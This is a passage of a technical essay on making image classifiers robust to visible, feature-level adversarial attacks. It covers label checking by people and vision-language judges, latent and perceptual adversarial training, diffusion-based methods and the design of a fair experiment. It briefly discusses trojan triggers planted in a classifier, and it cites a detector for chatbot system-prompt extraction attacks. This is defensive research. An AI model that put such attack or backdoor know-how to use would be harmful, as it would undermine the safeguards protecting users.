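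Even a perfectly disguised patch can make an image's label ambiguous or wrong. A photo of a bee with the crane patch added shows both a bee and a crane, and ImageNet has classes for both. If the training label is only "bee", the classifier has to learn which of the two objects the developer meant. The patch can also hide a small bee completely, which makes the label "bee" wrong.

### What people saw

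Dunn and colleagues and Poursaeed and colleagues both had people check labels, with very different results.

In each of Dunn and colleagues' tests, five judges looked at about 192 BigGAN images before any attack, and a majority rejected about 53 of them, or 28%. The judges saw the intended label and chose one of four answers: the picture shows this, it shows something else, it is unclear, or it isn't an image of anything meaningful. The rejected images therefore include blurry and broken pictures as well as pictures of the wrong thing.

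The judges also don't seem to have been very consistent. For one pixel-trained classifier, they rejected 43 of 166 images in one test and 69 of 164 in another. Dunn and colleagues used the same starting images throughout, apart from small differences in number, so the two sets must have been nearly identical, and most of the difference presumably came from the judges.

Poursaeed and colleagues showed 4,800 attacked StyleGAN images to three workers each. The majority vote matched the label for 99.2% of the images. The rate was 99.7% for changes to the noise numbers and 98.7% for changes to the style numbers.

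Several differences could explain the gap:

- The set of classes. Poursaeed and colleagues' workers picked from a list of 12 scenes and objects, such as bedrooms, cars and cats. A vague picture of a room still looks more like a bedroom than a cat. Dunn and colleagues' judges faced 1,000 classes, including similar species, and had a button for looking up unfamiliar ones.
- The generator. BigGAN had to learn all 1,000 classes, while StyleGAN had to learn only a few kinds of picture.
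- The size of the change. This can't explain why judges rejected images that nobody had attacked. It does matter within Poursaeed and colleagues' study, where the coarser style changes led to about four times as many mismatches as the noise changes.

Images can fail to match their labels even when there are few classes. MNIST has only ten digits, but more than a tenth of Song and colleagues' MNIST attacks failed this kind of check.

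Neither study reports how often an attack changes the true class of an ImageNet photo, which is the number a developer most needs. The 28% is BigGAN's failure rate, and the 0.8% comes from a much easier set of classes. At a 28% failure rate, a developer who starts from generated pictures would need about 139,000 BigGAN images to get 100,000 with a clear label. Starting from real photos avoids most of this waste.

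### Examples chosen for their strength

Published examples are a poor guide to how many attacks would be usable. Casper and colleagues showed only the 10 strongest of 100 patches, the top 5 of 64 patches optimised on other classifiers, and the top 5 of 16 channel attacks. This is a reasonable way to show that an attack can work, but if the best 5 of 64 patches are usable, the usable share could be anywhere from 8% to nearly 100%.

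They also ranked the attacks by the classifier's confidence in the target class, which doesn't measure whether the label is still clear. The strongest patches might also all exploit the same weakness, but training needs variety. A developer would have to randomly sample all attempts, including failures, and count how many fool the classifier and still have an unambiguous label.

### Automated checks

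The simplest automatic check is a limit on the size of the change. Dunn and colleagues suggest using this instead of human judges for developers who can accept a few label errors. A tighter limit lets through fewer images whose class has changed, but also fewer successful attacks.

No measure of distance can make this trade-off disappear unless it already solves the classification problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with human labels if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class:

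$$o(x_1) = o(x) \neq o(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x,x_1) < d(x,x_2)$$

With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest example, without training a classifier. This applies to perceptual distances such as LPIPS as well as to pixel limits. But a screening rule doesn't have to be perfect, so a rough distance can still be useful.

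A second classifier can also check the label, but it may accept wrongly labelled images or reject correctly labelled ones. Dunn and colleagues asked people only about images that the classifier under test had already labelled as intended, and people rejected 28% of them. A classifier with excessive invariance is even less reliable. The one with the mathematical proof gave the original label to 96 of 100 altered digits, so it would have passed at least 33 of the 37 that people relabelled. A normal classifier may reject a correctly labelled image because the attack fools it too, and the developer then loses the kind of hard example that the training is supposed to provide.

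Hu and colleagues use the unattacked copy of each image as evidence of what the picture shows, to avoid depending on a second classifier's label for the attacked image. If the classifier recognises the copy and the two pictures look nearly the same, the label probably holds for both. They argue that comparing two similar pictures is easier than recognising what is in them, and relies less on the high-level features that an attack can exploit. Their harder test uses broader categories, which also helps because a small change is unlikely to turn a canoe into something that isn't a boat. The method assumes that the classifier is right about the copy, and it does not help with attacks that make large changes.

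### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, which makes them the most flexible automatic judges, and they have improved quickly. In *ImgEdit* (2025), a model fine-tuned to score edited images came within one point of the human score on almost 70% of 60 images, more often than GPT-4o-mini did. In *VETO* (2026), Google's Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 87.0% of 300 edited images when asked whether the edit had succeeded. Qwen, an open-weight model, agreed on 71.9% of 285. Pairs of people agreed 82.1% of the time. Gemini's higher rate doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because it was compared with a majority vote, which is less noisy than one person's answer.

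Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most of the answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini's kappa was 0.60, which implies an expected chance agreement on about two-thirds of the images.

How reliably a model can check an image depends heavily on how the question is worded. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, on generated pictures. When asked whether a particular object appeared, the model agreed with people at a kappa of 0.83, close to the 0.86 between two people. When it had to choose one of four subtler descriptions of the picture, kappa was only 0.46. For an image labeled "bee" whose target class is "fly", a developer should therefore ask "Is there a bee?" and "Is there a fly?" separately,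 and keep the image only if the answers are yes and no, respectively. The second question would also catch patches that look like the target class.

Vision-language models used as judges may be too lenient with degraded images. In *DifFRACT* (2026), one such model mostly agreed with annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. But in one set of heavily altered images, it rated 71.3% as degraded, while the annotators rated 92.5% as degraded.

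None of these tests used images optimised to make a classifier fail, so they probably understate the error rate on attacks. Hu and colleagues made images to attack a small CLIP model and showed them to larger models, which had to choose between police car, ambulance, taxi and school bus. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 35% wrong among the images whose unattacked copies it had recognised. Going by the percentages, this is probably about 13 images out of 37, so the figure is rough, but it shows that the judge and the classifier can share a weakness. A judge that makes the same mistake as the classifier would discard a correctly labelled image or, worse, confirm the wrong class as its new label.

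### Searching real photos for patches

Copy/paste attacks avoid broken pictures, but the original version needed a person to spot the motif. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search:

1. For a source and a target class, make ten patches with an image generator.
2. Run these and 265,457 real images through the classifier, and record its latent for each in the layer just before the output.
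3. Pick the 300 real images whose latents are most similar to those of the generated patches, leaving out any for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 source photos at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the classifier's confidence in the target the most.

The search found successful patches for all nine of the earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet that the researchers knew of. It also found new attacks that are easy to describe. For example, adding a cat to a photo of an envelope makes the classifier label the photo a carton.

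They then ran the search for all 1,000 classes, pairing each with the five classes the classifier most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 patches the search selected, 3,451 (6.9%) worked at least half the time. For unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, only 1 in 1,000 did. These rates are only for patches already selected as the best ten of 300.

Step 3 helps keep the labels correct. As a control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of photos of the target class and selected the best in the same way, and 10.4% of these worked at least half the time. Selecting patches only by success would therefore tend to favour pictures of the target itself, which would make the classifier's answer partly right. But the classifier under attack does the filtering, so it can miss pictures of the target that it doesn't recognise. A person or an independent model should check the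 selected patches.

Checking the images is manageable because there are only 3,451 successful patches. Pasting each one into 29 photos would give about 100,000 training images, but people would have to check only the patches and a sample of those images. An envelope with a cat on it still shows two ImageNet classes, so it would be fairer to train the classifier to accept either answer and reject only "carton".

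### Checking 100,000 images

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 attack images, each different, and that 5% no longer match their labels. That is more than in Poursaeed and colleagues' study and less than in Song and colleagues'. Suppose also that a person needs five seconds per image and gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and that an automatic judge passes 30% of the mislabelled images and rejects 10% of the good ones. If all mistakes are independent, the results are:

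| Check | Hours of human work | Good images kept | Mislabelled images kept | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Automatic judge | 0 | 85,500 | 1,500 | 1.7% |
| One person | 139 | 85,500 | 500 | 0.6% |
| Majority of three people | 417 | 92,340 | 140 | 0.15% |
| Automatic judge, then one person | 121 | 76,950 | 150 | 0.2% |

Checking images with the automatic judge and then one person leaves nearly as few label errors as checking with three people, and takes less than a third of the work. It also discards about 15,000 more good images, which the developer can replace by running more attacks.

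However, the assumption of independence is too optimistic, because some images mislead nearly everyone or are ambiguous in a way that a quick look doesn't reveal. If 1,000 of the 5,000 mislabelled images are like this, a majority vote of three people lets about 1,100 through instead of 140, and the share of wrong labels is 1.2%. Adding more people barely reduces the number of these images that get through.

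Having people check every image is impractical when training generates new attacks on each pass. At the same speed, having three people check each image would take about 5,300 hours for one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and 480,000 hours for 90 passes. A developer could instead rely on an automatic judge and have people check a random sample of 1,000 images from each pass, which would take about four hours with three people per image. If 5% of the sample is mislabelled, the true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. That estimate is precise enough for the developer to notice when the attacks have started to change what the images show, and to tighten the limit before the next pass.

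## Do other training methods give the same robustness more cheaply?

Several other methods take far less computation than feature-level training. But researchers have tested them mainly on small or subtle changes, so it is unclear whether they would keep a model from mistaking a bee for a fly when a traffic light is pasted into the image.

### The case for general stability

Nobody can list all attack families in advance. A developer who trains on patches and then on recolouring may still have no defence against the next method, and training on each new family can require more compute and weaken the defence against the old ones. Making the classifier's answers stable in general may be better. Stephen Casper, who led the 2021 paper that proposed feature-level training, later worked on this approach. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper,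 Schulze and colleagues argue that the space of possible inputs is too large to search for every failure.

A classifier should ignore some large changes to an image but not others. Adding a traffic light to a photo of a bee shouldn't change its answer, but replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple should. General methods mostly avoid having to distinguish the two by training for stability only under changes that are small by some measure, so they may miss coarse, visible ones. A feature-level attack with a checked label gives the classifier a specific example of a large change it should ignore.

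### Perturbing the classifier's latent

Latent adversarial training splits the classifier in two. The first part, f, turns an image into a latent, and the second part, g, turns that latent into an answer. The attack changes the latent instead of the image:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two parts, δᵢ is the change to the latent of image i, and ε limits its size. Casper and colleagues reason that later layers represent concepts compactly, so perturbing the latent there may cause a failure for which nobody has found a picture. They don't expect a real attacker to have access to the latent. However, some perturbed latents are ones that no real picture can produce. To reduce this risk, they kept each perturbed latent within the range of values in the current batch.

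They tested the method by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for one epoch, then testing it against 18 held-out attacks from the later version of ImageNet-UA. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network with pixel-level attacks and with random changes to its latent. They repeated each kind of training with several limits and saved the network at several points. The trade-off curve plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy for the networks that no other network beats on both.

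Latent adversarial training produced every network on this curve. It increased the area under the curve by 1.68 times as much as pixel-level training did. Most of the networks saved during pixel-level training were less robust to the 18 attacks than the original network. But pixel-level training helped against such attacks in ImageNet-UA's results, and it improved robustness in some of these runs. One epoch of fine-tuning may have been too short for the benefit to appear reliably.

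The attack changed the latent just before the ResNet-50 averages its grid of values and applies a final linear layer. Each search step only passes through these last operations, so the search should take very little computation. But an attack this late can do little more than reduce the margin by which the correct class outscores the others, so the training is roughly equivalent to training for a larger margin. The researchers tried several layers and chose this one for its high clean and robust accuracy. If they measured robust accuracy on the same 18 attacks, those attacks were not entirely held out.

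Another part of the experiment, closer to the traffic-light problem, tested how well each kind of training removed trojans. A trojan is a deliberate weakness that makes a network give a particular wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears. Before the training, the researchers planted eight trojans in the network. Four had patches of 64 × 64 pixels as triggers, and four had natural features that already appeared in some photos. For the patches, latent training again improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than pixel-level training, but for the natural features the advantage was only 1.5%.

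A natural feature that triggers a wrong label is much like a traffic light that makes the classifier mistake a bee for a fly, so the 1.5% is discouraging. But it may have a simpler explanation, because the fine-tuning used ordinary ImageNet photos, some of which presumably contained the same natural features with correct labels. Any fine-tuning could then weaken these trojans, leaving less room for the methods to differ.

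Casper and colleagues also found latent training less predictable than pixel-level training. The results depend on the choice of layer, and there is no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation, so a developer has to do several trial runs.

### Training only an adapter

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, also attack the classifier's latent, but the fastest version of their method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only an adapter, a small network inserted among its later layers. The adapter learns to separate out the part of the latent that stays stable under attack and passes on only that part. A training batch took 0.44 seconds, compared with 1.86 seconds for ordinary training with PGD.

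On CIFAR-10, a normally trained classifier with an adapter scored 92.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255 when the attacker knew the classifier but not the adapter, and 2.5% when the attacker knew both. The protection therefore comes almost entirely from keeping the adapter secret.

The adapter did more for a classifier that already had pixel-level adversarial training. Against an attacker with full access, it raised one strong classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to 72.2% under L-infinity AutoAttack and from 31.1% to 40.1% under the L2 version. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point. The training had not used L2 attacks, so the L2 gain is some evidence of transfer, but only from one pixel limit to another. The developer also has to adversarially train the classifier first.

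The only colour attack in the paper is recolouring, apparently with the adapter hidden. The classifier scored 77.8% when the adapter had trained on pixel attacks, but only 29.2% in the setting that gave the 0.44-second batches. If this holds more widely, much of the time saved comes from giving up robustness to unseen attacks.

### Limiting how different an image looks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the pixel limit with a limit on visual difference. They use LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network and compares the outputs of its layers. If φ(x) is the list of all these outputs for image x, scaled so that no layer dominates because of its size, then the distance and the training objective are

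$$d(x,\tilde{x}) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})\|_2, \qquad \min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\Big]$$

Either a separate network or the classifier itself can measure the distance. To check that LPIPS matches what people notice, the researchers collected about 14,000 judgements of whether two images were the same. The average LPIPS distance for each kind and strength of attack correlated closely (r = 0.94) with how often people noticed a difference.

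They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and tested them on five attacks. A normally trained ResNet-50 got 89.1% of the clean images right but no more than 2.4% under any attack. The table shows percent accuracy after adversarial training. "All five" is the share of images that a classifier got right under every attack, and "Perceptual" is the researchers' strongest attack within the LPIPS limit.

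| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training raised the best score on all five attacks together from 12.3% to 32.5%, without using any of them. The gain came from better resistance to spatial warping and recolouring. On the other three attacks, the perceptually trained classifier did slightly worse than the L2-trained one.

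These attacks are less unfamiliar than they seem. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual limit already contains a large part of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' own results support this, since nearly every image that was vulnerable to an L2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual one. The result is therefore useful evidence that one well-chosen limit can cover several kinds of subtle change, but weaker evidence about attacks outside the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a visible patch is outside it. Loosening the limit enough to allow patches would also allow many changes that alter the true class.

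Even within the limit, the classifier scored only 2.4% under the strongest perceptual attack. Poursaeed and colleagues also found that perceptual training protected much less against StyleGAN attacks than training on those attacks did.

Perceptual training doesn't take much more computation than pixel-level training. A ten-step perceptual search takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes when the classifier being trained is also used to measure distances, compared with ten of each for PGD. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, the perceptual search takes about 40% more computation. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training took a quarter as long as training on all the test attacks together, and was more robust to their union.

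### Penalising changes in the output

Variation regularisation is the forerunner of the penalty in Dai and colleagues' method for adding defences one at a time. It penalises the largest distance between the outputs for two attacked versions of an image, whereas the later penalty compares an attacked version with the clean image. For the features h that a classifier computes, they define the variation over a set of changes N as

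$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

Suppose a developer trains on a set of changes S, and the attacker can use a larger set T that includes S. Let L_S and L_T be the classifier's average worst-case losses over the two sets. The researchers prove that

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where ρ limits how quickly the loss can change with the classifier's output, and σ limits how quickly that output can change with h. A small variation over T therefore guarantees a small gap.

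The bound can be very loose. In most of the experiments, h is the classifier's full list of class scores, so σ is 1, and for cross-entropy ρ is √2. If the attacks in T move the scores by a distance of 3 on average, the bound allows the loss to rise by 4.2, which is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 1%.

The developer also doesn't know T, and can measure the variation only over S. The theory therefore needs an expansion function s, which turns a small variation over S into a limit on the variation over T:

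$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big), \qquad s(0)=0$$

Dai and colleagues proved that such a function exists between pixel limits when the features are linear and their weights meet a certain condition. They also measured 315 saved ResNet-18 networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough, again between pixel limits.

An expansion function may not exist for pasted objects, however. A flexible enough network could give identical scores to every image within 8/255 of a photo but quite different scores once a traffic light appears in it. The variation would then be zero over S but nonzero over T, so no expansion function could exist. Trained networks may not behave this way in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

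The training objective is the usual adversarial loss plus the penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 on L-infinity attacks at 8/255 and tested it on those attacks, larger L-infinity changes, L2 changes, spatial warping and recolouring. The penalty raised union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, from 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. Recolouring hardly mattered in this test because it fooled the classifier only on images where the training attack also did. The trade-off was milder on ImageNette, where union accuracy rose from 25.7% to 31.8% and clean accuracy fell from 80.6% to 78.0%.

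The penalty helped most when combined with perceptual training. With a fairly tight perceptual limit on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on the union of four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, and accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 2.2% to 29.7%. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. With a looser limit in training, union accuracy was already 27.8% without the penalty, which added one point.

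These perceptual scores depend heavily on how the attack searches for mistakes. The final model with the looser limit scored 56.9% under one perceptual attack and 30.8% under another, although both attacks had the same limit. Since the first attack missed so many mistakes, the second may have missed some too, and the true worst-case score may be below 30.8%.

### Generated images and diffusion models

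Generated images can also make pixel-level training more effective. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, labelled its images with a normal classifier, and added them to the real photos for adversarial training. Accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 8/255 reached 66.1%, nine points above the previous best without extra real data. On ImageNet, the gain was only 0.9 points. Their main tests used the same kind of pixel limit as training, so they provide little evidence about unseen attacks.

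By 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* had reported a best result of 72.0% on the same test, with 95.1% clean accuracy. Its method adds a loss that pulls the classifier's latent for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's latent for a slightly noisy copy of the original. A small extra network translates between the two latents and is discarded after training.

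The paper also includes an L2 attack not used in training. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent after pixel-level training within an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

| Classifier | Additions to pixel-level training | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.9 | 49.4 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Diffusion latent | 74.5 | 51.8 | 44.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Generated images | 74.4 | 54.3 | 43.5 |
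| ConvNeXt-B | Both | 76.3 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.8 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Diffusion latent | 76.2 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Generated images | 74.7 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Both | 76.9 | 55.5 | 55.8 |

Adding the diffusion latent always helped more against the unseen attack than against the one used in training. Generated images alone had mixed effects. For the vision transformer (ViT-B/16), they raised accuracy by 3.3 points under the L-infinity attack but lowered it by 2.5 points under the L2 attack.

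This is still a narrow test of unseen attacks. The L2 limit is 2.0 with pixel values from 0 to 1, or 510 on the 0 to 255 scale, while pasting in a patch can easily change an image by about 7,800. The paper leaves other kinds of attack to future work.

Using the diffusion latent lengthened training by about 4% on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet, not counting the time to train the diffusion model and generate the images. At the reported speed, a full 100-epoch ImageNet run takes about 130 H100-hours.

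Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, avoided adversarial training by freezing a diffusion model and training only a small classifier on its latent. One version reached 46.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. However, the method adds random noise to every input, which can mislead an attack that follows gradients. When *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* repeated the test with an attack that accounts for this randomness, accuracy fell to 17.3%.

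### Costs and missing comparisons

The table shows computation relative to ordinary pixel-level training. The last column covers only tests on attacks that make a visible, nameable change, not subtle warping or recolouring.

| Method | What it needs | Computation | Tested on feature-level attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level training | A generator and a way to check labels | From slightly less, with reused patches, to dozens of times more, with fresh diffusion attacks | Yes, mostly on the family used in training |
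| Latent adversarial training (Casper and colleagues) | A good choice of layer and limit | Probably less per run, but several trial runs | Partly: visible overlays and natural-feature trojans, but no image generators |
| Adapter (Wu and colleagues) | A classifier that is already robust, or a secret adapter | About a quarter per batch, plus the classifier's own training | No |
| Perceptual training (Laidlaw and colleagues) | A network that measures visual difference | About 1.4 times as much | Only by Poursaeed and colleagues, with StyleGAN |
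| Variation regularisation (Dai and colleagues) | An attack to start from | About twice as much in the 2025 follow-up | No |
| Generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | An image generator and a normal classifier to label its pictures | Similar per image, but the best run was five times as long | No |
| Diffusion latent (*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*) | A diffusion model | 1.04 to 1.13 times as much | No |
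| Frozen diffusion model (Yagoda and colleagues) | A diffusion model, also when the classifier is in use | Much less, since only a small classifier trains | No |

None of the papers on these alternatives compares its method with training on a generator's attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues compared perceptual training with it, and their StyleGAN-trained classifier did slightly better against attacks that neither method had used in training. But they tested only ten kinds of scene, and did so before variation regularisation had improved perceptual training, so the gap might now be smaller or reversed.

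The papers also don't test their methods on generated patches, pasted objects or diffusion-based attacks. These methods are worth trying first because they need few resources, but without such tests we don't know whether they can replace feature-level training.

A fair comparison should also give each method the same amount of computation. By the earlier estimate, a single round of BigGAN attacks on ImageNet takes about 5,300 H100-hours, enough for about 40 full runs with the diffusion latent or for training a much larger classifier. Training a larger classifier is a strong alternative, since larger or better pretrained classifiers have sometimes been at least as robust to visible changes as pixel-trained ones.

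Developers may be able to combine the two approaches. Variation regularisation works with any set of attacks that a developer can search, so S could be the set of patches that a generator can produce. The penalty would then discourage the classifier from changing its scores when the patch changes, which might also make it more robust to patches from other generators. None of these papers tried this.

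## What experiment would show that it works?

A fair test would compare two classifiers that have the same clean accuracy and took the same amount of computation to train. Both train on pixel-level attacks, but only one also trains on feature-level attacks. If the proposal works, that classifier should do better against a kind of feature-level attack that neither has trained on.

To run the test, a developer chooses several attack families, leaves out one at a time, and then attacks the classifier with the missing one. For a left-out family k, the result is

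$$\Delta_k = R_k(\text{trained on every family except } k) - R_k(\text{control})$$

where R_k is robust accuracy under attacks from family k. One positive Δ_k might only mean that k resembles a family in the training set, so the claim needs positive values for most families.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that nobody can properly test a defence until its developers state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here, the attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label, knows its parameters, and can make any change that family k allows up to a fixed limit. A small trial before training can set the limit, for example at the strongest setting where people still give 98% of the images their original label.

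### Equal clean accuracy and equal computation

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy a lot or hardly at all. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared with normal models of the same architecture ranged from 20.5 points worse on clean images to 0.4 points better. If one classifier scores 76% on clean images and 38% under attack, and another scores 72% and 40%, it isn't clear which training method is better. To find out, the developer can train models with each method on a few different shares of attacked images, plot clean against robust accuracy, and compare the methods at the same clean accuracy. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to confirm that clean accuracies match to within about half a point.

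The computation total should include running the generator, failed searches, automatic screening and trial runs to choose settings. Feature-level attacks take so much computation that a control given the same total could train for much longer, but that may not be the best use of it. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubling a CIFAR-10 run from 400 to 800 passes raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 63.4% to 64.0%. The control could use a larger classifier instead. The fairest rule is to let each method use its computation in whatever way works best, as long as nobody uses the test attacks to decide.

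### Leaving out a kind of change

The attack families should differ in what they change, not just in strength. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) point out that for a model trained on L2 changes of up to 0.50, a change of 0.51 is technically an unseen attack. Robustness to that attack would be very little evidence of robustness to pasted objects.

One reasonable split is:

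| Family | Attacks for training | Attacks for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Added object | BigGAN patches | Patches from a diffusion model |
| Texture and colour | Late layers of BigGAN | Written edits to surfaces, made by an image editor |
| Shape and pose | Early layers of BigGAN | Rendered 3D objects |
| Background and weather | A diffusion model with text prompts | Written edits to the scene, made by an image editor |

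*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses this kind of design to test a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks from each of four families when that family was left out of its training data. This result could mean that the detector learned something general, or that the four families are very similar.

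The test attacks need a different generator from the training attacks because generators leave traces in their images. A classifier trained on thousands of BigGAN patches could learn to ignore anything with BigGAN's typical blur, and would then seem robust to every BigGAN attack, whatever feature the attack changed. If the classifier is robust to BigGAN's attacks on shape but not to rendered changes of shape, it has probably learned to recognize BigGAN's traces instead of becoming robust to changes of shape.

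The closest existing experiment is *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned face recognisers on edits to a face's StyleGAN latent, such as slight changes of age or pose, and tested them on DiffPrivate, an attack that uses a diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose by up to 46.3% against DiffPrivate and by up to 28.6% against the paper's own StyleGAN attack. Defences not designed for such edits gained at most 6.0% against the StyleGAN attack.

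This is encouraging evidence of transfer from one generator to another, but both attacks edit the same sorts of facial features, so it doesn't test transfer to another kind of change. The researchers also found that JPEG compression, which mostly removes fine detail, made DiffPrivate much less successful. This suggests that DiffPrivate works partly by adding faint pixel noise. Partly for this reason, they included pixel-level attacks on the edited faces in training, so some of the 46.3% may come from ordinary pixel-level robustness. A developer can check this by testing whether the attacks still work after compression, and by training one version without the pixel-level attacks.

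One test generator may not be enough either. DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up images before recognition, helped against DiffPrivate but made things worse against the StyleGAN attack. Testing only on DiffPrivate would have made it look like a good general defence.

### How to read the results

The next table shows invented results for three families. Each entry is robust accuracy in percent, and italics mark the family that a classifier didn't train on.

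| Training | Added object | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level only | *20* | *34* | *28* |
| Pixel-level, texture and shape | *22* | 55 | 49 |
| Pixel-level, object and shape | 51 | *45* | 50 |
| Pixel-level, object and texture | 52 | 56 | *29* |

The key comparison in each column is between the top row and the other number in italics. Accuracy rises by 2 points for added objects, 11 for texture and 1 for shape. Training on the family itself raises accuracy by about 32, 22 and 22 points respectively, so half of the benefit carries over to texture and almost none to added objects or shape. A developer worried about pasted traffic lights would still have to train on pasted objects.

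Averaging across a row would hide where the gain comes from. The classifier trained on texture and shape averages 42%, compared with 27% for pixel-level training, but nearly all of that gain comes from the two families in its training set.

### Controls

A large gain where the method should help could still have a simpler cause than training on attacks. Each control below starts from the same pixel-trained classifier and gets the same amount of compute.

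| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| More pixel-level training | The gain comes from longer training |
| A larger classifier with pixel-level training | The same computation would do more good in a larger model |
| Unedited images from the same generators | The gain comes from more varied pictures |
| Random edits from the same generators, as large as the attacks | The gain comes from seeing edited pictures, and the search for mistakes adds nothing |
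| Attacks on the classifier's latent | Making the classifier more stable in general works as well |
| Patches of random noise or harmless objects | The classifier has only learned to cope with partly hidden objects |

The control with random edits is probably the hardest to beat. In a study of adding defences one at a time, Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on L-infinity attacks and penalised changes in its output. A penalty based on random noise raised accuracy under spatial warping, which wasn't in the training, from 6.3% to 42.3%, while one based on a search for the most harmful change raised it only to 19.5%. But the random version also lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points, against 2.4 for the search, and a fair comparison needs equal clean accuracy.

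Training on unedited generated images is also a strong control, since such images raised one ImageNet model's accuracy under pixel-level attack by almost five points. In the MultiRobustBench experiments, adding a million generated images to the training data improved the average score over nine kinds of attack but left the worst score about the same. This control might therefore match feature-level training on average but do worse on the hardest kind of attack.

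The last control applies only to patches. *IPG* (2025) trains object detectors on adversarial patches and also tests them on patches of random noise. It reports that the training made the detectors more robust to partly covered objects in general. This robustness is useful, but a developer can also get it by pasting grey squares onto the training photos.

The experiment would be large but possible, at about 101,000 V100-hours, or roughly 25,000 H100-hours if an H100 is four times as fast. At the speed of Dunn and colleagues' BigGAN attack, one run of ten fine-tuning passes on 100 ImageNet classes, with seven-step attacks in half the batches, would take about 750 V100-hours. Feature-level training, random edits and unedited images each need four versions, one for each family. The remaining general controls (more pixel-level training, a larger classifier and attacks on the latent) need one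 each, which brings the total to 15 versions. Training each version with three shares of attacked images, and three repeats of each, makes 135 runs.

### Attacking the trained classifiers

Testers need to design new attacks against each classifier, including the controls, and try to make it fail. Reusing the attacks made against the original classifier is only a minimum. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because a model can learn to resist one search method without becoming robust.

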